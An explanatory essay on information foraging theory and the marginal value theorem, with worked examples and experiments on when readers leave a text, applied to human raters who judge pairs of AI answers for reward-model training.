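# Information foraging theory and when readers abandon a document

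## What it means to treat reading as foraging

Information foraging theory is a theory in psychology and human-computer interaction about how people find, choose and read information. Its mathematics comes from optimal foraging theory, the part of behavioural ecology concerned with how an animal should feed to get the most energy for its time. The reader takes the place of the animal, and text takes the place of food. Much of the theory concerns when to leave one source for another.

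Suppose a rater, a person who scores or compares answers written by an AI model, has to pick the better of two answers shown side by side. Both answer a question about replacing a boiler, and each is about eight hundred words long. Seven more pairs are waiting, and the pay is the same however long each pair takes. The rater stops about halfway through answer A, where it starts going over the costs a second time, and so never sees the dangerous advice about a gas valve in its last paragraph. The rater then reads some of answer B, picks A, and moves on to the next pair.

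The boiler example is invented, but people do this kind of work. A data worker in India told AlgorithmWatch, in *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that the task was to analyse, validate and compare two answers. In September, Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relayed a 404 Media report that OpenAI has people rating its models' output. Contractors who graded Bard, the Google chatbot that preceded Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes per response, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, and under Google's guidelines they did not have to do a "rigorous fact check".

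In an experiment described in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid 300 people three dollars each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of answers, a little over three thousand words in total. The text was blurry until the mouse passed over it, so the software could log which words each person uncovered. People skipped the later parts of answers more than the earlier parts, even though they had been told to read both answers carefully.

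### From feeding animals to reading people

Ecologists had long studied how animals look for food and select it. With optimal foraging theory, they began to study how animals *should* do so. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* dates the first papers to take this approach to 1966. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, describes three kinds of assumption the approach requires. The modeller has to specify the decision under study (such as how long to stay at a bush), the currency for measuring success, and the constraints on what the animal can do. The modeller then calculates the best available choice, and the biologist checks whether the animal makes it.

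In the early 1990s, Peter Pirolli, a cognitive psychologist, and Stuart Card, a colleague at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, began applying the idea of foraging to information (Winerman, 2012, *Tracking the scent of information*). Starting from a complaint about design, Pirolli and Card (1995) argued in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* that where information is plentiful, the real problem is the user's limited time rather than collecting more information. They compared how people find information with how animals get food. Typing a search is like a wolf going out to hunt, while setting up a filter and letting relevant items arrive is like a spider building a web and waiting.

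Pirolli and Card applied their theory to Scatter/Gather, a program for browsing very large document collections. It sorted the collection into clusters and showed a few typical words and titles for each. The user could open a cluster and go through its titles, or pool several clusters and have the program sort them again. The 1995 paper was more a demonstration of a method than a test of it, because the timings behind its model came from four Xerox researchers, including Pirolli and Card.

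*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) names the theory's three parts patch, scent and diet models. Patch models deal with how long a forager should stay in one place and how to make it richer, as when a reader sorts a list or searches a page for a keyword. Scent models deal with where to go next. Scent is the value a reader expects from unread material, based on cues such as headings and link text. Diet models deal with which kinds of items are worth taking.

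An example shows how a diet model works. Suppose a researcher spends ten minutes finding each good report and ten more reading it, and gets six useful facts from it, or 0.3 facts a minute. The search also turns up forum threads on the same subject, each of which takes five minutes to read and gives one fact, or 0.2 a minute. The researcher should ignore the threads, because spending those five minutes finding and reading reports would yield 1.5 facts on average. This holds however many threads there are. Pirolli and Card give the everyday example of junk mail, which doesn't become worth reading just because more of it arrives. But if good reports were scarcer and each took fifty minutes to find, reports alone would yield only 0.1 facts a minute, and the threads would be worth reading.

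There is some evidence that people behave this way. In an experiment with Scatter/Gather, participants searched a collection of more than 740,000 documents for ones relevant to topics at three levels of difficulty. The hard topics had 56 relevant documents on average and the easy ones had 865. People selected more clusters as the topics got easier. *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection* (Pirolli, 1997) reports that a diet model predicts this, and that its predicted number of clusters was within about 25 per cent of the observed number. Pirolli calls the model coarse and does not set out the data behind the comparison, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

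### The basic terms

A *patch* is a bounded stretch of material that a reader can stay in or leave. In Scatter/Gather it was a cluster of documents. It can also be a paragraph, a web page or a library shelf, and *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of how blind people get technical help, counts a single AI-written response as one. Patches can contain smaller patches. Answer A is a patch and so is each paragraph in it, so any claim about a reader "leaving the patch" needs to include the patch's size.

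The *currency* is what the reader is trying to gain. For a student it may be facts learned, for someone with a leaking boiler an answer to a question, and for a rater confidence in a verdict. The same passage can be worth different amounts to each of them. When answer A goes through the costs a second time, the student learns nothing, but the rater learns that A is repetitive. Sometimes the currency is money. Bryant repeats an example of Pirolli's in which a shopper who was about to pay X for a product finds it elsewhere for Y, using C in effort, so the information was worth X − Y − C. As Bryant points out, most tasks have no such price, and even here it is unclear how to put C in dollars.

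A weak spot in the theory is that an analyst who chooses the currency after watching the behaviour can make almost any stopping point look sensible. Pirolli and Card avoided this by fixing the currency in the task instructions as the number of relevant documents collected. Nobody sets a currency for an ordinary reader, and even a rater told to "choose the more helpful answer" may in practice be working for something else, such as finishing the task.

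A *gain curve* shows the total value a reader has taken from a patch as a function of the time spent in it. Suppose a Scatter/Gather user goes down a list in which one title in five is relevant, in no particular order. Judging a title takes two seconds, and copying out a relevant one takes five more. The average title takes 2 + (0.2 × 5) = 3 seconds and yields a fifth of a document, so the user gains one document every fifteen seconds. This rate is the same throughout the list, so the gain curve is a straight line. In general, if P is the share of relevant titles, s the time to judge a title and h the time to handle a relevant one, the gain after time t is Pt / (s + Ph).

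If the list is sorted so that the titles most likely to be relevant come first, the reader finds the same documents sooner, and the curve of relevant documents found over time climbs steeply and then flattens. Pirolli and Card suspected that most information tasks have curves that flatten, partly because relevant documents repeat one another. A news report that puts the main facts first has this kind of curve. A detective story does not, and neither does an answer that is sound for seven hundred words and dangerous in the last fifty. For a reader looking for errors, that answer's curve stays nearly flat until it jumps at the end, and the reader can't predict the jump from the flat part.

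*Travel cost* is the time or effort it takes to get from one patch to the next, such as a bird's flight between bushes or a reader's click, wait for a page to load and search for the right place on it. The rater can get from A to B with a movement of the eyes, but checking the claim about the gas valve means opening a browser tab, writing a search and finding a source good enough to trust.

With these terms the quantity at the centre of the theory is short to write down. If G is the total gain, and the reader spends a time T₁ between patches and T₂ inside them, the rate of gain is

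R = G / (T₁ + T₂).

A person who takes four minutes to find a page and six to read it, and learns five facts, has gained half a fact a minute. According to the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, a forager maximizes this rate over the long run by leaving each patch (here, a page) when its current rate of gain has dropped to the average for the whole environment.

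*Satisficing* is Herbert Simon's word for accepting what meets a set threshold instead of seeking the best. Somebody who wants to know when a museum closes takes the first page that gives a time. A satisficing rater might stop at the first serious flaw in B and choose A. Satisficing conflicts in one respect with the idea that people maximise a rate. A reader who maximises R leaves sooner when the alternatives get better, while a reader with a fixed threshold stays until it is met, whatever else is available. Pirolli and Card saw less of a conflict. They accepted that people probably do satisfice, but replied that satisficing can often be described as optimising locally, with limited resources and imperfect information among the constraints. Their reply is fair if the modeller specifies the constraints in advance, because constraints added afterwards can make any model fit.

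### Three things that "abandoning a document" can mean

A reader can leave a paragraph without abandoning the document. For example, a rater who comes to the costs a second time in answer A may skip to the next heading or the conclusion and continue reading from there.

A reader can also leave one text for another that seems likely to offer more. Ecologists built the patch model for this case, in which a forager can always move to another bush, so the value of staying depends on how good the other bushes are likely to be. A reader who switches can later return to the first text.

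A rater can also stop without being drawn to another text, having seen enough to choose that further reading would not change the verdict. A threshold describes this more naturally than a comparison between patches does. The distinction blurs a little when more pairs are waiting, because the next pair is then a richer patch and the rater has to give a verdict to reach it.

The three respond to different changes. Clearer headings affect skipping. A more promising answer B makes the reader leave A sooner. A bonus for every error caught would make a rater want more evidence before deciding, but might have little effect on a reader who skips a paragraph because it looks redundant. All three appear in a log as a stretch of words that nobody looked at. Researchers summarise such logs by coverage, the share of a text's words that a reader looked at for long enough to read them. Low coverage alone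 does not show that someone read carelessly because, as De Langis and colleagues note, it can also come from a decision so clear-cut that little reading was necessary.

### How a rater's verdict trains a model

What a rater did not read matters because the rater's verdict is used to train AI models. A rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt is a preference judgment, and developers collect many of these to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number. Training adjusts it until the answers that people chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers they turned down. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the numbers for A and B. Equal numbers mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means a probability of about 88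 per cent. If raters give scores instead of choosing, the developer can train the reward model to predict the scores. The developer then trains the AI model itself to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the boiler example, the stored judgment normally consists of the prompt, both answers in full, and the choice of A, with no record of where the rater stopped reading. The reward model therefore learns from the whole of A, including the gas valve, as an example of what people prefer, though the rater had no view on the gas valve.

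### A claim about fit

Information foraging theory is a claim about how behaviour fits its environment, not about what readers compute, so the rater need not have been working out rates of gain. Pirolli separates four levels at which one can study a person using a computer: why people do what they do, what they do, how they process information to do it, and how the brain physically carries it out. Foraging theory belongs to the first level. Models of mental processing belong to the third and need their own evidence. The same gap exists in biology. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2018) points out that the marginal value theorem does not describe the animal's internal decision process. A bird can leave a bush at about the right moment by following a crude habit, and a reader can leave a document the same way.

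According to Bryant, Pirolli also believes that people find information using mental mechanisms that evolved for finding food. That may be true, but the models do not depend on it, because practice or a pay scheme could produce the same fit between behaviour and surroundings.

A reading strategy also fits a particular environment. The rater receives a fixed payment, works through a queue of pairs and usually faces no penalty for an error that nobody notices. Stopping halfway down answer A may suit those conditions very well. The developer buying the judgment wants something else, and whether the rater's stopping point serves the developer depends on how closely the task ties the rater's gain to the developer's.

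## The marginal value theorem: when leaving is optimal

To judge how well a reader's stopping point suits an environment, we need a best stopping point to compare it with. Charnov's marginal value theorem provides one, and it assumes very little about biology. In *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013) say it has been used to study how long a male animal should spend mating and when a virus should burst the bacterium it has grown in. *The Rising Entropy of English in the Attention Economy* (2021) derives the theorem for items of information.

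### Deriving the theorem

Start with texts that are all alike. Each has the same gain curve g(t), where t is the time spent reading it, and the next one is always a time T away. One round of travelling and reading takes T + t and yields g(t), so the long-run rate of gain is

R(t) = g(t) / (T + t).

The reader controls only t. A reader who stays too briefly spends most of the day travelling, and one who stays too long spends it on dregs. To find the best t, differentiate:

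R′(t) = [g′(t)(T + t) − g(t)] / (T + t)².

Here g′(t) is the slope of the gain curve, or how fast the text is yielding value at that moment. The denominator is always positive, so R stops rising when the top line reaches zero, which happens when

g′(t*) = g(t*) / (T + t*).

The right-hand side is R(t*), so at the best leaving time the current rate of gain equals the average rate. The same result follows without calculus. A new mark raises a student's average only if it is above that average. Likewise, another second of reading raises the average rate of gain only if that second yields more than the average. For t* to be a maximum, the gain curve must also be bending downwards there. This condition matters a great deal for texts that start slowly.

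*A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) includes the standard drawing of the result. Time runs from left to right and gain runs upwards, with the reader arriving at time zero. A mark at a distance T to the left of zero shows when the journey began. A straight line from the mark to any point on the gain curve has a slope of gain divided by total time, which is R. The steepest line that reaches the curve only just touches it, and the point of contact gives the best leaving time. For a longer journey, the mark moves left, the line gets flatter, and the point of contact moves right.

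### A worked example

Suppose that g(t) = 1 − e^(−t/60), with t in seconds, and that 1 stands for everything the text has to offer. The reader gains quickly at first and ever more slowly after that, with about 63 per cent of the value in hand after a minute. For this curve the theorem's condition simplifies to

e^(t*/60) = 1 + (T + t*)/60,

which is easy to solve by trial and error.

| Travel cost | Best reading time | Share of the value taken | Texts' worth of value per minute |
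|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 11 seconds | 16% | 0.84 |
| 10 seconds | 32 seconds | 41% | 0.59 |
| 60 seconds | 69 seconds | 68% | 0.32 |
| 5 minutes | 125 seconds | 88% | 0.12 |

When texts are ten seconds apart, a reader who leaves each one after 32 seconds gets 35 texts' worth of value from an hour's reading, even though more than half the value of each text is left behind. A reader who spends two minutes on each text takes 86 per cent of its value but gets only 24 texts' worth in the hour.

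With a travel time of ten seconds, a reader who leaves at any point between 20 and 50 seconds loses less than 5 per cent of the best possible rate. Exact timing therefore matters little to readers, but the theorem is harder to test because quite different habits do almost equally well.

### Texts of unequal quality

Real texts differ. Let type i make up a share pᵢ of the texts a reader comes across, with its own gain curve gᵢ and travel cost Tᵢ. The long-run rate is now the average gain per text divided by the average time per text:

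R = Σ pᵢgᵢ(tᵢ) / Σ pᵢ(Tᵢ + tᵢ).

R* is the highest value this rate can reach. The reader should leave each type worth reading when gᵢ′(tᵢ*) = R* and skip the other types. This threshold is the same for every type, so the reader should stay longer with a good text only because its marginal yield takes longer to fall to R*. The tangent drawing no longer gives the answer, since R* depends on all the reading times at once. *The Rising Entropy of English in the Attention Economy* describes a procedure that adds one type at a time to the reader's diet and recalculates R* after each addition.

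The best reading time for a text depends on the other texts in the collection. In the worked example, the texts are ten seconds apart and the best reading time is 32 seconds. Replacing half of them with weak texts, which yield half as much at every moment, raises the best time for a good text to 43 seconds and lowers it to less than two seconds for a weak one, assuming the reader can tell which is which on arrival. If every text were weak, the best time would still be 32 seconds, because halving all the gains halves both sides of the condition and leaves t* unchanged.

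The average reading time is about 22 seconds in the mixed collection, compared with 32 seconds for either kind of text on its own. Calcagno and colleagues show that for curves like these, variety always lowers the average reading time. They also warn that the average text alone is generally not enough to predict how readers should respond to a change in the collection.

### What follows for readers

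The best-known prediction is that readers should leave sooner when the next text is closer. Calcagno and colleagues prove that this also holds when patches are unequal and when travel takes effort as well as time. Stephens (1990) reports in *Foraging Theory* that, as predicted, animals stay longer in a patch when travel time is longer, in almost every case biologists have studied. Wolfe reports in *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time* that people in simple laboratory tasks do the same.

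This trend is weaker support for Charnov's exact condition than it seems because, as Stephens notes, the biologist John McNamara argued that any model in which foragers maximise a rate would predict it. The models' numerical predictions have fared worse. In a table of 125 studies of patch and diet models, Stephens and a colleague found only 11 clear numerical fits, although about 64 per cent of the studies had not set out to test numerical predictions.

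A richer environment should also make readers leave a text sooner if good texts become more common or the other texts improve, because either change raises R*. If every text doubles in value, the best time to leave stays the same. If only the current text improves, the reader should stay with it longer.

Writers can also help readers get the same content in less time. Suppose they edit all the texts in the worked example so that each takes half as long to read. With ten seconds between texts, the best reading time per text falls from 32 seconds to 22, while the share of its value that readers get rises from 41 per cent to 51. Readers can therefore leave sooner because the writing is better.

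*MVT Explorer* (Pavlic, 2026), an interactive version of the theorem, describes R* as an opportunity cost of time. Staying with a text is optimal only while the reader gains from it at least as fast as they could elsewhere. The reader doesn't need a particular alternative in mind, since R* is an average over everything else there is to read.

### How well texts fit the assumptions

The theorem rests on some strong assumptions. Charnov and his coauthors thought the simple models had reasonable support but would need a lot of modification (Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov, 1977, *Optimal foraging*).

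The reader has to know the average rate. Somebody who reads product reviews every day has a fair idea of what the next one will yield, but a student on the first day of a new subject has almost none. Misjudging the rate does less harm than one might expect. In the worked example with a ten-second travel time, a reader who believes the environment is half as rich as it really is will stay for 73 seconds instead of 32, and will achieve a rate 14 per cent below the best possible.

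The theorem also assumes that the reader learns nothing about a text while reading it. The best leaving time for each type of text is fixed in advance, as if people decided how long to spend on an article before opening it. But readers plainly do learn as they read. Someone who gives up on an answer after two absurd sentences leaves because they have found out that it had little value to begin with, not because they have used that value up. Stephens treats depletion and learning as separate economic reasons to leave, the first due to Charnov and the second to the ecologist Allan Oaten.

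Learning while searching a patch can matter far more than recognising its type in advance. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* models patches that come in two sizes, where even patches that look alike hold very different amounts of prey. A forager that updates its expectations as it searches finds about 8.07 prey per unit of time. That rate falls by about 43 per cent if the forager ignores what it learns inside a patch, but by only about 1 per cent if it treats both sizes alike. These figures come from one set of assumptions about how prey are spread, with very large differences between patches, but AI-written answers of similar length and layout may well differ in quality just as much.

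The marginal value theorem also assumes that foraging continues over the long run. Dunning's *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models* describes this as a repeating environment, where there is always another patch ahead. A rater comparing two answers has only those two, and can return to the first and resume reading where they stopped. The one-second row of the table assumes an endless supply of new answers, so it doesn't apply to two answers shown side by side.

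A long-run average also ignores risk. Stephens gives the example of two food sources with the same mean yield, one a hundred times as variable as the other. Under the basic theory, an animal should have no preference between them, but real animals do. Yellow-eyed juncos, which are small birds, preferred the certain option when they had enough food and the variable one when they were running short. A reader who needs one reliable figure before a meeting in five minutes is in a similar position, because the chance of finding nothing matters more than the average number of facts per minute.

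Finally, the reader has to gain information smoothly and, eventually, at a falling rate. An encyclopedia article with the main facts at the top fits this condition quite well. Many texts don't, including the two kinds discussed below.

### An answer with a long preamble

An AI-written answer might begin by restating the question, calling it interesting and describing what will follow. The reader spends 40 seconds on this opening and learns nothing useful. The rest of the answer yields value as in the worked example, so the gain curve is flat, then steep, then flat again.

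The theorem permits S-shaped curves, because Stephens's version of the assumption requires only that the curve eventually bend downwards. But an S-shaped curve can have the required slope at two points, once where it is getting steeper and once where it is levelling off. Only the later point can be a maximum. The earlier one is the worst place to stop, because the reader has got through the dull part and is about to gain more from the text. A reader who left whenever the current yield was below average would abandon every text with any preamble.

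McNamara's version of the leaving condition, which *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* sets out, deals with this by looking ahead. The forager considers every plan for continuing, and for each one works out

expected further gain − R* × expected further time.

The reader should stay as long as the best plan for the current text yields more than the same time spent elsewhere at the rate R*. Suppose the other answers have no preamble and are ten seconds apart, so that R* is about 0.0098 texts' worth per second. At the start of the preamble, the best plan is to sit through its 40 seconds and then read for 32. This would yield 0.41, but the same 72 seconds elsewhere would yield 0.0098 × 72, or about 0.70, so the reader should leave at once. Thirty-five seconds later, only five seconds of preamble remain. The plan would now take 37 seconds, which would yield only about 0.36 elsewhere,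 so the reader should stay.

The break-even point is a preamble of exactly ten seconds, because that is the travel time to an equally good answer without a preamble. So a reader should put up with a delay inside a text only for as long as it takes to get to a fresh one. Time already spent on the preamble is irrelevant, but the reader has to guess how much of the preamble is left.

The result changes if every answer begins this way. Readers must then sit through 40 seconds before the useful part, which has the same effect as a longer journey. The optimal visit grows from 32 seconds to 104, including 64 on the useful part, and the rate of gain falls from 0.59 to about 0.35 texts' worth per minute. A developer who measured engagement by time spent would see readers staying more than three times as long, even though the answers had become worse.

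### A proof that fails in its last line

Suppose a reader is checking whether a forty-line proof is sound, and its only flaw is in line 40. The gain curve is flat for thirty-nine lines and then jumps. A predator that catches prey one at a time has the same sort of curve, and *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* points out that the theorem does not apply directly in that case, because the slope is nearly always zero. The usual fix is to use expected gain, averaged over all the patches that look like this one, but the best time to leave then depends on where the reader expects flaws to be.

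Suppose there is an even chance that the proof contains one flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of its forty lines, and that the reader will recognise it on sight. The chance that the first line is wrong is 1.25 per cent. If the first thirty-nine lines are sound, the chance that the last one is wrong is 2.4 per cent, because the flaw has fewer places left to be. The reader's confidence that the proof is sound rises from 50 per cent to 57 after ten clean lines, 67 after twenty, 80 after thirty and 100 after forty. This curve bends upwards throughout, the opposite of what the theorem requires.

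McNamara's condition still applies. If each line takes thirty seconds to check, a reader who stops on finding a flaw will check about thirty lines on average, which takes fifteen minutes, and has a one-in-two chance of finding one. Checking is therefore worthwhile if catching a flaw is worth more than about thirty minutes of other reading. With one line left, that threshold has dropped to about twenty minutes, so if checking was worth starting, it is worth continuing until the reader finds a flaw or reaches the end.

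The best time to stop changes if the reader has a different belief about errors. Suppose that half of all proofs come from careful authors and have no flaws, while the rest come from careless authors who get each line wrong one time in five. The first line then has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. After ten clean lines, the author is probably careful, and the chance that the next line is wrong has fallen to about 2 per cent. Stopping there could be reasonable, but a reader who did so would approve a proof that first fails in line 40.

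A clean first half of a proof can be a reason to continue or to stop, and the text alone is not enough to tell which. If careful authors do slip up in their last lines, a reader who stops at line ten is wrong about how flaws are spread, and a better sense of timing would not fix that. Even a reader with correct beliefs who follows the best policy over many proofs will accept some bad ones whenever checking to the end takes more time than it is worth.

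What the reader counts as gain also matters. A student who wants the main idea of the same proof may have it by line 15 and gain little from the remaining 25 lines. The student's gain curve then flattens early, and Charnov's condition is a good guide to when to stop reading.

### A fixed amount of time

Suppose that a reader has a set number of seconds B for a set group of texts, and that nothing comes afterwards. The problem is now to make the total gain Σ gᵢ(tᵢ) as large as possible while Σ tᵢ = B, after taking off any time needed for travel. If one text is yielding more per second than another, the reader does better by moving a second from the poorer to the richer. This stops being true only when the current yields are equal, so

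gᵢ′(tᵢ*) = λ for every text that gets any time.

λ is the value of one more second. It replaces R* but is not an average, and it depends on the available texts and the time available for them.

A reader with 100 seconds to divide between one good text and one weak text from the worked example does best by spending 71 seconds on the good one and 29 on the weak one. At that point both texts are yielding about 0.0051 per second, below the average of 0.0089 over the whole 100 seconds. A rule of leaving when the yield falls to the average would have the reader stop much earlier, but here there is no other text to move to. With only 40 seconds, the reader should spend all of it on the good text. People also seem to favor the better source, at least in simple tasks. *Discretionary Task Interleaving*, by Payne, Duggan and Neth, reports word-making experiments in which participants spent more time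 on the set of letters that yielded more words.

The contractors who had three minutes for each of Bard's responses faced this kind of problem when they divided those minutes among paragraphs. A rater who is paid per pair and has a long queue is closer to Charnov's case, because they can spend every minute they save on another pair.

Son and Sethi (2006), in *Metacognitive Control and Optimal Learning*, studied how a learner should divide limited time among several items. When learning curves flatten steadily, the learner should give more time to the items known least well. When the curves are S-shaped, so that learning starts slowly, the best division depends on how much time is available, in ways that Son and Sethi call "complex and surprising".

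This can happen when two answers each begin with a 40-second preamble. With 60 seconds in total, a reader who splits the time evenly sees only preambles, while one who spends it all on one answer gets 28 per cent of that answer's value. Reading only one answer remains better until the total reaches about 143 seconds. Beyond that, the reader should divide the time equally, so a slight increase in total time cuts the time for the first answer from 143 seconds to 72. Readers seem unlikely to find this rule by habit.

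### When the reader can ask for another answer

The texts discussed so far existed before the reader arrived, but a chatbot user can have a new one written on request. In *Information Farming*, Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) compare this change to the shift from gathering food to growing it. In their analogy, a prompt is a seed, and follow-up requests grow the answer, prune it or weed out its errors. They argue that the user no longer travels from patch to patch and can reuse a good prompt, whereas someone who searches for material must repeat most of the work for the next article. They expect farming to displace much of today's foraging.

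Part of this is a fall in travel time, and the theorem implies that people should read less of each answer when another is so easy to get. If finding another useful page took a minute and asking for another answer takes ten seconds, the best reading time in the worked example drops from 69 seconds to 32, and the share of each text read drops from 68 per cent to 41. Besides staying or leaving, a reader can also change the text, for example by asking for the answer without the 40-second preamble.

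Farming differs from foraging less than the metaphor suggests. Pirolli and Card's patch models already covered ways of making a patch richer, such as sorting a list. Someone refining an answer through a series of prompts still has to decide when another round is no longer worth the time, and Azzopardi and Roegiest accept that diminishing returns still apply. They also describe foraging and farming as complementary. An AI agent that searches the web to write a report still visits patches, in place of the user.

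Their claim of higher yields for less effort is less secure. *Information Farming* is a perspectives paper with no experiment. The studies it draws on show people writing long prompts, asking follow-up questions and checking citations, but they don't show that this yields more per minute. The amount of text produced is a poor measure of what a reader has gained. Azzopardi and Roegiest themselves suggest that weeding probably takes much more effort than pruning, because the user first has to find the errors. They also cite studies suggesting that people who rely heavily on AI tools build up "cognitive debt", engaging less critically with the material and retaining less of it.

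Checking an answer can take up all the time saved by getting it faster. Suppose a new answer takes ten seconds to get, but the reader must spend 50 seconds checking it before relying on any of it. Getting and checking each answer then takes a fixed 60 seconds, the same as the old journey, and the best reading time is again 69 seconds. A reader who skips the check will seem to gain information faster, but only because the gains include false statements.

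Reading one answer also partly depletes the next answer to the same question. Azzopardi and Roegiest cite a comparison in which six AI systems, given the same queries, produced broadly similar information in very different wording. A reader who has just finished one answer will find much of the next repetitive, and the third will offer even less new information. The average rate of gain falls with each request, so the reader has more reason to stay with the first answer than the ten-second travel time suggests.

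## The rules people use to decide when to leave

The marginal value theorem gives the best time to leave a text, but doesn't explain how a reader could recognize it. Useful facts turn up one by one, with gaps between them, so a reader can only estimate the current rate of gain from those found so far. Biologists have worked out several simple leaving rules that an animal could follow with that information, and psychologists have tested them on people. Most of the tests use fish, berries or jumbled letters instead of prose, because it is much easier to tell when a player has caught a fish than when a reader has learned something.

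### Four simple rules

A forager using a *fixed-time rule* leaves every patch after the same amount of time, regardless of what it has found there. One using a *fixed-number rule* leaves after a set number of finds. A rater who stops at the first serious flaw in an answer is following a fixed-number rule with the number set at one.

Under a *giving-up-time rule*, the forager leaves after a set time, say 40 seconds, without a find. Each find restarts the clock.

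*Green's rule* works like a parking meter. The forager arrives with an allowance of time, which runs down steadily, and each find adds some more. Payne and colleagues express this as an equation for the length of a visit, which in slightly different symbols is

V = a + bn,

where a is the starting allowance, b is the extra time for each find, and n is the number of finds.

Suppose a reader starts with an allowance of 40 seconds and each find adds 15. A reader who finds nothing leaves after 40 seconds. A reader who finds something at 10 seconds and again at 30 leaves after 70. A find only adds time if it comes before the allowance runs out, so a reader who has found nothing by 40 seconds misses a fact they would have reached at 45.

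Green's rule depends on the whole visit, while a giving-up-time rule depends only on the time since the last find. A reader who makes five finds in the first 20 seconds and none afterwards would stay in the patch until 115 seconds under Green's rule, but would leave after 60 seconds with a giving-up time of 40 seconds. But if a text yields one useful fact every 25 seconds, a reader following Green's rule leaves after 70 seconds, while one following the giving-up-time rule reads to the end.

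### How the spread of finds decides the best rule

*Patch leaving in humans* (Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd, 2008) describes how one of the three researchers sometimes spends a week turning over leaves on the forest floor to look for slugs. Finding one or two in a hollow could mean that it is a good spot, or that fewer slugs are left there. The right conclusion depends on how slugs are distributed among hollows.

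Hutchinson and colleagues built a computer game in which players fish at a series of ponds. Each fish in a pond has a 0.5 per cent chance of surfacing in any second, so a pond with ten fish yields about one every 20 seconds at first, then slows as the player catches them. The ponds look alike and hold 9.7 fish on average. In one version, every pond has nine or ten fish. In another, the numbers vary at random, following a Poisson distribution. In the clustered versions, the variance is 4.4 times as large, so more ponds have very many or very few fish.

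The table shows how many fish a player should expect to remain after a minute of waiting, calculated from the game's rates. For simplicity, the even ponds hold exactly ten.

| How the fish are spread | Expected number left after no catches | Expected number left after five catches | Effect a catch should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 10 | 5 | Leave sooner |
| At random | 7.2 | 7.2 | None |
| In clusters | 3.8 | 10.5 | Stay longer |

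In the even ponds, each catch leaves one fewer fish. In the random ponds, each fish has a 74 per cent chance of still being there after a minute, and the number that have surfaced does not help predict how many remain. The expected remainder is therefore 9.7 × 0.74, or 7.2, however many the player has caught. In the clustered ponds, the expected remainder after n catches is about 1.34 × (2.85 + n). Each catch raises the estimate because a pond that yields fish quickly is probably one of the rich ones.

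A player who knows how the fish are spread should therefore use a fixed-number rule in even ponds, a fixed-time rule in random ponds, and something close to Green's rule in clustered ponds. The time since the last catch adds no useful information in any of these cases if the player keeps track of the number of catches and the total time.

A giving-up-time rule uses neither of these but still does well. In simulations by Hutchinson and colleagues, the best version achieved 97 per cent of the highest possible rate in clustered ponds and 88 per cent in even ones. It is also safer for a forager who has misjudged the environment. In clustered ponds, a giving-up time tuned to even ponds still achieved 97 per cent, while the best policy for even ponds achieved only 41 per cent because its user waits in poor ponds for fish that aren't there.

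The same logic applies to someone looking for mistakes. A student who knows that an exercise contains only one planted error can stop after finding it. An editor who finds one false reference in an essay has good reason to check the others, because false references tend to come from careless authors.

### What people go by

After four minutes of practice, a hundred people played the fishing game for 45 minutes and earned 20 cents a fish. They could move to a new pond whenever they liked but could not go back. Each move took 25 seconds, or 15 in one of the two clustered versions. They had no clocks, but a panel on the screen showed how many fish they had caught at the current pond.

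In all four versions, people stayed at a pond about 19 seconds longer for each extra fish they caught. That was close to the best response in the clustered ponds, about 17 seconds. In the random ponds, the best response was only 3 seconds, roughly the time it takes to land a fish, and in the even ponds a catch should have shortened the stay. The best rule in the even ponds was to leave after a fixed number of catches, but nobody did this, although it was easy to follow.

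The players were probably reacting to the gaps between catches, although the 19 seconds per catch resemble Green's rule. When Hutchinson and colleagues analysed which cues predicted departure from second to second, they found that the time since the last catch, the gap before that catch and the total time at the pond all mattered. The number of catches added nothing, even though it was always on the screen. The players' own accounts agree with this, as 58 said they had used the time since the last catch "very often", compared with 29 for the number of catches. A player who reacts to gaps will stay longer where fish come quickly, so the result resembles Green's rule even if the player never counts catches.

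People do not leave after a fixed time without success either. In *Fishing for the Right Words*, Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) gave 60 German speakers a series of nine-letter sequences and paid them for each noun they could make. A new sequence took 25 seconds to appear. Players were 2.5 times as likely to leave at a given moment if 30 seconds had passed since their last word than if five had. But in about half of the sequences a typical player saw, they had already stayed through a longer gap between words than the gap before they left. Under a strict giving-up-time rule, they would have left during the longer gap.

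The experiments by Payne and colleagues are closer to a rater's position, because participants had just two patches and could return to either. In one, 24 students had ten minutes to find words in two sets of seven letters, and could divide the time as they liked. They switched nearly seven times on average and gave 59 per cent of their time to the easier set. The best share was about 75 per cent, estimated from the rates at which other students had found words.

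The students waited longer without a word before leaving the harder set than before leaving the easier one. Green's rule predicts this, because words come more often in the easier set, so the last word is likely to be recent when the allowance runs out. But the rule could not account for the size of the difference. Nor could it account for the 26 per cent of departures from the easier set that came within six seconds of a word, since under the rule a new word should have kept the student there longer.

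Payne and colleagues therefore added a one-in-ten chance of leaving immediately after any word. With a starting allowance of 30 seconds and 18 more for each word, this model matched the time spent on each set, the number of switches and the waits before leaving, but underestimated the longest gaps between words. Wilke and colleagues point out that Payne's team did not test whether a rule based on recent gaps would fit better. The fishing results give some reason to think it might.

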